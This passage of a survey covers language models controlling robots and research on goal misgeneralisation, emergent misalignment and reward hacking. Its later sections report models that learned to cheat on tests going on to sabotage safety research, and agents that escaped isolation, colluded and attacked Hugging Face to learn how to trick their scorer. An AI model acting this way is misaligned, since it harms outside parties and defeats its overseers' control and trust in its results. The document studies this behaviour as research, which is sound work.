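This calculation is correct for the expert's choices, which depended on where the prize was. The imitator's choice was random and provides no information about the prize. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an action imposed from outside the process that produced the recordings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with a "do":

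$$P(\text{prize left}\mid do(\text{choose left}))=P(\text{prize left})=0.5$$

The mistake would matter if, for example, the imitator could pay a small fee to look behind the door before committing to it. An imitator that is certain the prize is there has no reason to pay. If it opens the door and finds nothing, it is in a situation that never appears in the recordings, so the false belief also leads to distribution shift.

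More recordings of the same kind can't fix this, because the expert is right in all of them. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because a policy without the expert's information can't reproduce the expert's choices. The problem disappears if the expert and the imitator observe the same things, because the choice then reveals nothing the imitator didn't already know.

Robot demonstrations can easily break that condition. A person controlling a robot remotely may have watched someone put a spoon in the left drawer before the recording began. The robot then learns to go straight to a drawer without first looking for the spoon. Ross and colleagues' Mario expert had a similar advantage because it was a planning program with access to the game's full internal state.

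Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its actions as interventions if training includes counterfactual error signals, in which the learner chooses first and the expert then shows the right choice. The data then include cases where the learner chose left and the prize was on the right, so its choice stops predicting where the prize is. DAgger's labels can have the same effect, because the expert provides them after the learner acts.

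Writers also know things they leave out of the text. A biographer usually looks up a date of birth before writing it down, but the text contains only the date. A language model can produce a plausible date without looking anything up, then continue as though a biographer had checked it.

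## Language models that control robots

Engineers can bring a language model's general knowledge to a robot in two ways. They can fine-tune a pretrained model on robot recordings to make a vision-language-action model, or they can leave the language model unchanged and let it operate the robot through software, as it would operate a computer. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the second approach to a puppeteer working a puppet.

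Isola says many researchers thought language models might plan for robots but were unsuitable for full control. They argued that the models were too slow, had poor spatial understanding and knew too little about cause and effect in the physical world. Results from 2026 weaken these objections to a degree that depends on the task and on the software between the model and the motors.

### From camera image to motor command

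*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model as one that maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm movements. The network turns the images into vectors and processes them together with the words of the instruction. An output stage added during robot training then produces a movement, typically as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper. A conventional controller works out how the joints must move, and the cycle repeats with new images.

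A robot-use agent controls a robot indirectly, through software. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a language model write and run software, to simulated robots. The agent had terminal access to ROS 2, the standard software engineers use to read a robot's sensors and send it commands. It also had documentation and a few starter tools, such as one for saving a camera image, but no demonstrations or solutions.

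One task was to fit a nut over a peg. The agent saved an overhead picture and a depth image, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel. It opened the picture to identify the nut and the pegs, then wrote a program to calculate where they were. If u is a pixel's column, u₀ the centre column, d the depth and f the camera's focal length in pixels, the sideways distance from the centre is

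$$x=\frac{(u-u_0)\,d}{f}$$

Here f was about 579, so a pixel 100 columns from the centre with a depth of 1.15 m showed a point about 20 cm to the side. The program subtracted the depth from 2 m to get the point's height, in this case 0.85 m.

The agent's programs can call an inverse kinematics service to calculate the joint angles that put the hand at a given point. They then send the angles and their timing to the robot's controller, which drives the motors. After grasping the nut, the agent checked the wrist camera and the gap between the gripper's fingers. It also wrote a program that inserted the nut in seven short movements and read the force after each.

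Such a program can keep reading sensors and adjusting the robot without calling the language model again. Chu and colleagues found such feedback programs in about half of 1,500 episodes. One pulled a drawer in short bursts and stopped if the drawer no longer moved or if the gap between the gripper's fingers fell below 8 mm, a sign that they had lost the handle.

OpenRUA's agent had only sensor data, whereas some earlier agents read information directly from the simulator, such as exact object positions, that a physical robot wouldn't have. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) had also tried general software agents on robot manipulation, but Chu and colleagues list its system among those that used simulator information.

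### Moved objects and new instructions

LIBERO-PRO alters LIBERO's simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, to test whether a policy has learned more than a fixed movement. One alteration swaps the positions of objects, and another changes the target named in the instruction.

Chu and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO paper's finding that two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, averaged above 90% on standard LIBERO but scored 0% on three groups of tasks after these changes. OpenRUA, using Claude Opus 5, scored 91.8% on those three groups and 87.0% when a harder group, LIBERO-10, was included.

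The table also includes three other systems. π0.5 is a later version of π0. CaP-X is an agent that writes programs using prepared functions for perception and movement. Harness VLA is an agent that calls a vision-language-action model for some movements.

| System | Robot demonstrations | Three groups | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Yes | 0.0% | not reported |
| π0 | Yes | 0.0% | not reported |
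| π0.5 | Yes | 12.8% | not reported |
| CaP-X | No | 18.2% | not reported |
| Harness VLA, with Claude Code | Yes | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| OpenRUA | No | 91.8% | 87.0% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, and only roughly. Chu and colleagues copied the other systems' results from earlier papers, which used different language models, time limits and numbers of trials. Harness VLA had explored each task beforehand and could query the benchmark's success check during an attempt. OpenRUA had neither advantage, but it could take up to 500 model turns and four hours per attempt, and the simulator paused while it computed its next step. An attempt also counted as a success if the goal condition held at any moment, even if the agent later undid it.

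These differences could easily explain the gap of a few points between OpenRUA and Harness VLA, but they are a poor explanation for the gap between 0% and 91.8%, since extra time wouldn't help a policy that keeps reaching for where the bowl used to be.

But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgenticRoboRL* that another vision-language-action model, working alone, scored 50.0% across all four groups with the same two alterations. The 0% result therefore applies to two particular models and doesn't show that training on robot data always produces memorised movements.

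The agent's score also depends heavily on its language model. With the same workspace, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 24.0% of the LIBERO-10 attempts, compared with 72.5% for Opus 5 and 75.0% for Fable 5.1.

### Nuts, pegs and kitchens

CaP-Bench has seven tasks, including stacking, wiping and passing an object from one arm to another. OpenRUA succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, compared with 82.6% for programs that human experts had written for each task.

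The largest difference was on the nut task, where OpenRUA never failed and three earlier coding agents succeeded at most 9% of the time. Chu and colleagues point out that CaP-X had no function for reading force in simulation, so a program couldn't respond to contact. That can't fully explain the difference, because the human experts' programs succeeded 80% of the time with the benchmark's low-level functions.

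RoboCasa365 is much harder. Its 50 test tasks put a mobile robot in simulated kitchens, and 32 of them combine several steps. Half of those are "unseen", meaning the benchmark's pretraining demonstrations include no tasks of that type. The table includes two learned policies, RLDX-1 and GR00T N1.5.

| System | Single-step | Multi-step, seen | Multi-step, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLDX-1 | 60.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% |
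| GR00T N1.5, pretraining only | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GR00T N1.5, also trained on the test tasks | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| Harness VLA, with Codex | 92.0% | 61.0% | 13.8% |
| OpenRUA | 61.1% | 26.3% | 28.1% |

OpenRUA did about equally well on seen and unseen tasks, as expected, since it used no demonstrations of either. RLDX-1 and Harness VLA, which relies on RLDX-1 for some of its movements, did much worse on the unseen tasks. But OpenRUA still failed more than 70% of the multi-step attempts, and GR00T, after training on demonstrations of the unseen tasks, beat it by 14 points on them. These results support training on recorded demonstrations if a company knows which kitchen jobs its robot must do and can afford to record them.

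The agent had never seen the benchmark's tasks, and some of its failures resulted from unstated or contradictory scoring criteria. In 14 drawer episodes, for instance, it pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 mm, but the scoring program required more than 140 mm and the instruction didn't mention this. Such criteria explain 59 of the 104 failures on LIBERO-PRO, but only 38 of the 302 kitchen failures that Chu and colleagues analysed. In 125 of the other kitchen failures, the agent ran out of time or turns while dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as a base that shifted when the arm pushed against something. Another 76 were the agent's own errors, and 63 involved objects or forces beyond what the robot could handle.

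### How much the controller does

OpenRUA's agent never controls a motor directly, and language models do far worse with less help. Berman and colleagues had models choose each small movement of a simulated arm's hand on LIBERO tasks. The best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts and several never succeeded, even though the simulator paused between decisions. These models were older than Opus 5, so the comparison with OpenRUA doesn't separate the effects of a better model and a better interface.

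An experiment with a single model shows the effect of the interface more clearly. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the image to get the identity and distance of the object there. Its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference, which suggests that the model needed particular measurements more than additional pictures.

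*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a middle level of control, in which a general vision-language model proposes moves such as "move forward by 12.20mm" and a fixed controller carries them out. The model writes no code. With a small, fast model from the Qwen family, the system succeeded on 66.7% of unaltered tasks and 53.8% of altered ones. The alterations included kinds that the OpenRUA test left out, so the 53.8% isn't comparable with OpenRUA's 87.0%. Switching to the larger GPT-6 Sol raised success on unaltered tasks to 83.3%.

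A more accurate model can be slower. On 240 questions about what a robot should do next or whether it had made progress, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra answered 72.9% correctly and took 8.7 seconds per question, while the small Qwen model answered 52.1% correctly in less than 0.3 seconds. A delay of nine seconds is acceptable for an arm that has stopped above a cup but too long for a walking robot that has started to fall.

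Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 decisions per second, but the models they tested made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Having the model write a control program partly removes this limitation, and several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. None got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. When a pretrained walking policy handled balance and gait, models could steer the four-legged robot through simple navigation tasks.

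Language models can also supervise a vision-language-action model, but this doesn't always improve performance. On standard LIBERO tasks, MolmoAct, one such vision-language-action model, did better alone than when supervised by any of the language models Berman and colleagues tested. Mythos Preview, for example, often overrode actions that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

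### Tests on physical robots

All of OpenRUA's results come from tests its developers ran in simulation. They have released the code, so other researchers can repeat the tests. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors introduce noise, missing depth values and calibration errors, and that a physical scene keeps changing while a model is processing.

Other teams have tried different robot-use agents on physical arms. In *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), an agent selects targets and gripper positions on camera images, and conventional software plans the movement. It succeeded in all 25 trials of each of three tasks: placing a cube in a tray, stacking one cube on another and pressing a button. Before these trials, it practised each task until it first succeeded and kept written notes on what worked.

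These are easy tasks for a robot arm. On 40 more varied tasks in a simulator called RoboLab, the same agent succeeded 45% of the time. Two learned policies that Lee and colleagues also tested there, π0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, succeeded 30.75% and 42.25% of the time. The agent performed about as well as Cosmos 3, and its small lead could easily be due to chance because it made only 120 attempts.

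In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on tasks that involve more contact. The agent used a 27-billion-parameter model running on one workstation to control a physical arm. They gave it written procedures for handling certain toys, such as a red cylinder that fits a round hole, then asked it to handle toys of other colours, sizes and shapes. It completed 30 of 45 trials without human intervention, and the trials lasted between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes.

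The agent succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with cups but only 7 of 15 trials inserting a new peg, which had about 1 mm of clearance on each side. To make contact, the arm moved down in steps until the force changed. This loop ran in the robot's own software, so it didn't have to wait for the model. Many of the agent's mistakes were in perception and reasoning. In one trial it mistook the rectangular hole for the square one, then measured the clearance in nine different ways without questioning whether it had the right hole.

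Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on another physical arm, including trials in which people disturbed the scene. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a model that operates a physical Spot robot through a fixed set of tools for walking between places, taking pictures and handling objects.

Language models have been less successful at navigating buildings. Berman and colleagues asked several models to steer a physical four-legged robot once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. They missed turns or wrongly inferred that they had entered a corridor. In a separate test, when the target was reflected in a glass door, Grok 4.1 Fast drove the robot towards the door until someone stopped it.

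Language models can now act in embodied settings when the work is slow and on a tabletop, where the robot can wait and conventional software moves the arm. They still can't handle balance or other fast control unless something else closes the feedback loop. On long household jobs, they do poorly in simulation, and there is little evidence from physical robots.

Some people in the industry set a higher standard. Irving Chen, an executive at the humanoid maker Unitree, said in July that language models had yet to show the same ability with hardware as with software (KrASIA, 2026). He wants robots to do long, complex jobs reliably in changing environments. An agent that can spend an hour on a child's shape sorter doesn't meet that standard.

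### Using a language model or copying its training

These results support using language models as agents. They are much weaker evidence about whether engineers should train motor policies the way language models are trained, because OpenRUA trained no policy. It used a model already trained on text, images and code, and relied on the robot's existing software for everything else.

Jelley and colleagues preferred to borrow only the training method, partly because they thought language models acted poorly in complex environments. OpenRUA weakens that objection when the model controls a robot arm, but not when it controls something like Jelley and colleagues' fast-moving game character, because OpenRUA's simulator paused while the model was computing.

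Evidence that the training recipe works has to come from policies trained on actions, such as GR00T's improvement after it learned from demonstrations of the kitchen tasks. A failure of robot-use agents would not have shown that the recipe works. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a thesis by CaP-X's lead author, covers both approaches. Fu writes that robots don't yet benefit from the kind of scaling that made language models powerful.

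### Training the agents that write the code

Some researchers now apply the later stages of language model training to the robot-use agent itself. The model still outputs text or code, but its training examples and rewards come from robot tasks.

Liu and colleagues trained a planner with 9 billion parameters that tells a vision-language-action model what to do. They first fine-tuned it on successful runs by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The planner made six attempts from each starting position. Training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other valid attempts:

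$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq i}R_k$$

G is the number of valid attempts. If two of six succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/5 = −0.4. If all six succeed or all six fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size to write control programs without help from a learned motor policy. Its programs could call only two functions, one to get images and the robot's position and one to move the hand a single step. They fine-tuned the model on data from 100 successful runs by GPT-6 Astra.

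| Trained system | Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRoboRL | LIBERO-PRO | 18.1% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
| EmbodyAgent | Ten LIBERO tasks with new starting positions | 0% | 14% | 84% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the gain in AgenticRoboRL, and reinforcement learning produced most of it in EmbodyAgent. The amount of fine-tuning data may partly explain this difference, since Liu and colleagues used about 40,000 responses and Dai and colleagues used 1,475. Dai and colleagues' planner also had an easier task, because another model controlled the movements.

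Dai and colleagues attribute the weak result of fine-tuning to distribution shift, since their model had learned only from Astra's runs. When they used reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts, the median number of model calls per test fell from 36 to 11. This training also caused a new form of compounding error. When a program crashed, the error message stayed in the model's context and made another faulty program more likely. The researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each crash and ended a training attempt after four crashes.

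Both projects used a simulator to check whether the task was complete, instead of learning a reward from human preferences. Both tested their models on tasks from training, with new starting positions or altered scenes, so their results don't show that the skill transfers to new kinds of task.

Liu and colleagues used 2,304 attempts for reinforcement learning. If each attempt took 3.4 minutes, the shortest time in Talwar and colleagues' physical trials, one robot would need to practice continuously for more than five days.

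An agent can also learn from practice without changing its parameters. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes a coding agent that explores what its robot can do and saves the experience for later tasks. Lee and colleagues' agent improves its written notes in a similar way, but three rounds of revision raised its score on 40 simulated tasks from 19 to only 22.

Talwar and colleagues found a clearer benefit within a single session. When they rearranged the toys and asked the agent to repeat a task it had just completed, the agent took about half as long because it still had its measurements and programs. But if it had reached its first solution by a detour, it tended to repeat part of the detour.

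## Goals and values: what carries over from one kind of system to the other

Anyone who expects a well-behaved chatbot to become a well-behaved robot controller assumes that findings about alignment in one kind of system hold for the other. People make the same assumption in the opposite direction when they cite small game-playing agents as a warning about language models. A standard example comes from the platform game CoinRun.

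### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it with PPO on randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

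Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct and the agent kept its skills, but it used them to do something its designers didn't want. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do harm that an incompetent one couldn't.

Watching the training runs couldn't have revealed the problem. If R is a goal the agent might have and τ is a run that someone has observed, Bayes' rule gives

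$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here η(R) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal is to produce the run. "Get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves in training, so watching more training runs doesn't make either goal more plausible relative to the other. Suppose the coin is in the middle of the level. If an agent that wanted coins would run past it 5% of the time and an agent heading right would do so 90% of the time, one such run makes "go right" 18 times more plausible relative to "get the coin".

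The network also gets no training signal that separates the two goals, so which one it learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour simpler features and stand-ins that provide more frequent feedback than the real goal.

One formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that a policy receive low reward in a new setting and that its behaviour look more like the pursuit of some goal than like an arbitrary policy. The definition concerns only what the policy appears to optimise, so researchers can apply it to a language model without first settling whether the model has internal goals.

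Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level.

Success rates alone can make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference.

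Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing. The agent had come to pursue keys as a goal, which had been useful in training only for opening chests.

### A language model's version of the coin

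Suppose a company rewards a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, and every program that passes in training also works. Passing the tests and working then always go together, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. If someone later gives the model a faulty test and it skilfully writes a broken program that passes, it makes the same mistake as the CoinRun agent.

The tests used in real training often have loopholes, so a model can earn reward by cheating. This is called reward hacking, and it results from a flaw in the reward. Someone who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether a flawed reward caused its behavior.

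The CoinRun agent began with random parameters, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with a lot of knowledge about tests, cheating and what people think of cheats. People can also give a language model an instruction, such as "fix the program, even if the tests fail", while nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to look for the coin. Both differences could prevent a misunderstanding about the goal, but they could also produce behaviour that a small agent would never show.

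### Reward as reinforcement

CoinRun supports a point that Turner has made since 2022. In a simple policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, an action changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where α is the size of the step and R is now the reward received. The reward scales the update but isn't necessarily an input to the network, and a network can earn a high reward without representing reward at all.

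In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. He argues that using rewards in training isn't enough to produce a reward optimiser. The CoinRun agent wasn't one, since it ran past the coin, which was the only thing that earned a reward.

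The same question arises about animals. In slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agents, de Font Reaulx notes that theorists want reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and the thing the creature is ultimately trying to obtain. Turner argues that the first role doesn't imply the second.

He later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and REINFORCE. An agent that plans by searching for the moves with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue reward. Even with policy-gradient methods of this kind, the update rule doesn't prevent a network from learning to seek reward. Training could produce a network that itself learns from rewards as it acts, if it can observe them.

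A pretrained language model has a more direct route to reward-seeking, because its training data already describes rewards and AI systems that pursue them. If it happens to reason about its reward while succeeding at a task, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He points out that most reported reward hacking involves unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program. A model that does this may be trying to pass the test, please the user or finish quickly, and its behaviour would look the same in each case.

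In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner advised saying "policy" until someone has evidence of planning or goals. One commenter replied that treating a system as an agent still often predicts its outward behaviour well. For example, the description "it goes right" predicts what the CoinRun agent will do on a new level, whatever its network computes.

### Imitated characters

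The persona view is a more specific version of the idea that a language model is a simulator. Pretraining teaches the model to write as many kinds of character, and later training makes it usually write as one of them, a helpful assistant. On this view, the model's behavior depends mainly on which character it is writing as.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that this happened in roughly 20% of responses from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits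 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the persona explanation. Secretly insecure code is more typical of a malicious or subversive character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters.

The formula from CoinRun also works here, with characters in place of goals. Suppose the model starts with a 99% weight on a helpful assistant and 1% on a malicious one. If the helpful assistant would give an insecure answer 0.1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, a single insecure answer raises the malicious character's weight to about 83%. If the user has asked for insecure examples for a course, both characters would provide them, so the weights don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why the framing of the request could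 matter more than the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one.

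Ten features had strong effects. Strengthening the most important one made the original model malicious, and weakening it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because the texts that activated it most included quotations from morally questionable characters. About 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code.

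Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers on narrow topics such as car maintenance. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned in many of these tests. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model had already learned in pretraining.

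Later experiments support this suggestion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that suppressing a small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment in one open model from 27.7% to zero. The same directions existed before fine-tuning, and adding them to the original model made it misaligned.

The origin of the characters is less certain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the persona features in four open models to web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. A model apparently learns much more about its own role from training on a villain's answers than from training on stories about villains.

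A simple change of character doesn't explain every detail. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied considerably from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. *Persona-Model Collapse* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability to represent different characters.

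Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralisation, but it isn't quite the same because the training examples themselves were bad. In both cases, the training data fit several explanations, and the network's existing tendencies determined the result. In CoinRun, the network tended to pick up whatever was easy to learn from the screen. A language model's tendencies include associations from human writing, such as the one between secret sabotage and malice. An agent trained only on CoinRun has no such associations, so there is no reason to expect that rewarding it for one harmful trick would make it harmful in general.

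### When cheating generalises

Harmful fine-tuning is an artificial test because companies don't normally reward bad advice, but they do accidentally reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that language models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning on coding tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Using a system prompt during training that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of this.

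In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as making the program exit before any test ran. As the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose on separate tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

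Other runs included an inoculation prompt, part of which read "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had not learned to. The rewarded behaviour was much the same as in the runs without the prompt, so the difference in misalignment must have come largely from the meaning the prompt gave that behaviour. This is hard to explain if reinforcement learning simply makes a model want whatever earns a reward.

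The prompt doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment.

To change what cheating meant to the model before reinforcement learning began, Jose and Stastny then trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended that opinion in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

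They think the documents failed to override an existing association between cheating and misconduct, and may have strengthened it. Similar documents did work when they introduced a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions. For the inferential claim, this is a reason for caution about interviews and questionnaires, because a model's stated opinions didn't predict what it would learn from its next round of training, even though the model and the topic were the same.

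### Byrnes on imitation and consequences

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the good behaviour of current language models is little evidence of how future systems that learn mainly in other ways will behave. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he points out that a system that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and he sees only two practical explanations for how it could find the right ones.

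Byrnes believes language models get almost all their abilities by imitating people during pretraining, and he cites Yue and colleagues' pass@k results as support. Most people aren't ruthless, so models that imitate them aren't ruthless by default either.

In consequentialism, a system aims for certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes argues that they turn mild objectives into extreme ones. An objective such as "it's good if the human is happy" can lead the system to drug the human, and a rule against lying can become a rule against getting caught lying.

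Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to require consequentialism. As a test, he imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have built new sciences, as humanity did. The systems would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection has to depend on consequences, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the systems had learned by imitating people.

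A commenter objected that people also judge ideas by their consequences, but their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless. If a language model has picked up something like those instincts from human text, it might keep them while it learns from experience. Byrnes doubts that imitation captures how people keep learning over months and years. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, which makes older evidence about where the models' abilities come from less reliable.

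CoinRun fits only part of Byrnes's argument. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce a capable agent with a goal nobody intended, but the CoinRun agent wasn't ruthlessly maximising its reward. Byrnes is mostly concerned with agents that use a model of the world to plan, which the CoinRun agent didn't do. His argument therefore weakens inferences from both CoinRun and chatbots.

### Two reasons to deny that language models are agents

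Sutton rejects the comparison because he thinks a system without goals isn't intelligent. In the interview with Patel, he adopted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He also said that a language model isn't meaningfully surprised by events, since an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change it. Patel answered that models do adjust within a conversation, for instance when they abandon one approach to a math problem and try another.

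*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies more generally that objections like Sutton's confuse levels of description. Human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, but nobody concludes from this that people have no goals.

Sutton's objection is also weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning. By his standard, the right action is the one that earns a reward, and he granted that a mathematics model is "in some way given that goal" of finding a proof. He can still object that such a model stops learning once training ends, but a system with fixed parameters can pursue a goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

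Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, accept that language model agents act, but doubt that they are stable enough to count as ordinary agents. They argue that an agent has to be distinguishable from its surroundings and remain recognisably the same over time, and that four properties of language models undermine this. A language model keeps no record between calls, its outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour, and it receives everything as tokens. In their view, adding a memory or tools doesn't solve the problem, because the model just reads the stored information as more text.

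Lack of memory and randomness are also common in reinforcement learning. The CoinRun network had no memory from one frame to the next, and many standard policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. In reply to a similar objection, Perrier and Bennett argue that a conventional program rests on fixed formal code, whereas a prompt can change what a language model agent is.

That makes sensitivity to wording Perrier and Bennett's most important point. In inoculation prompting, for example, a few sentences changed what the model learned from the same kind of cheating. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how consistently each system behaves before and after it goes into use, instead of assuming that it has stable goals. They don't conclude that people should stop using such systems.

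### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, researchers got an unusual chance to examine the goals of a large group of agents outside a small experiment. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

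The agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to get the scorer to accept their results.

These agents may not be reward optimisers, although they look like them at first. Turner's definition requires a choice between a reward without the task and the task without a reward, and an agent with an impossible task never had the second option. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for others, which a system optimising only its own score wouldn't do. Their behaviour fits the goal "get results like ours accepted" better, but it might fit other goals equally well.

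The incident also complicates Perrier and Bennett's argument. One agent passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget, and the second then coordinated hundreds of others. The project could continue without any individual agent persisting, because the messages contained the project's aims and findings. The system as a whole was easier to describe as goal-directed than any single call to a model.

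METR relied on the agents' written reasoning, and used AI tools to analyse most of it because there was far too much for people to read. The investigation didn't cover training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would make it possible to answer that question.

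### What heavier reinforcement learning might change

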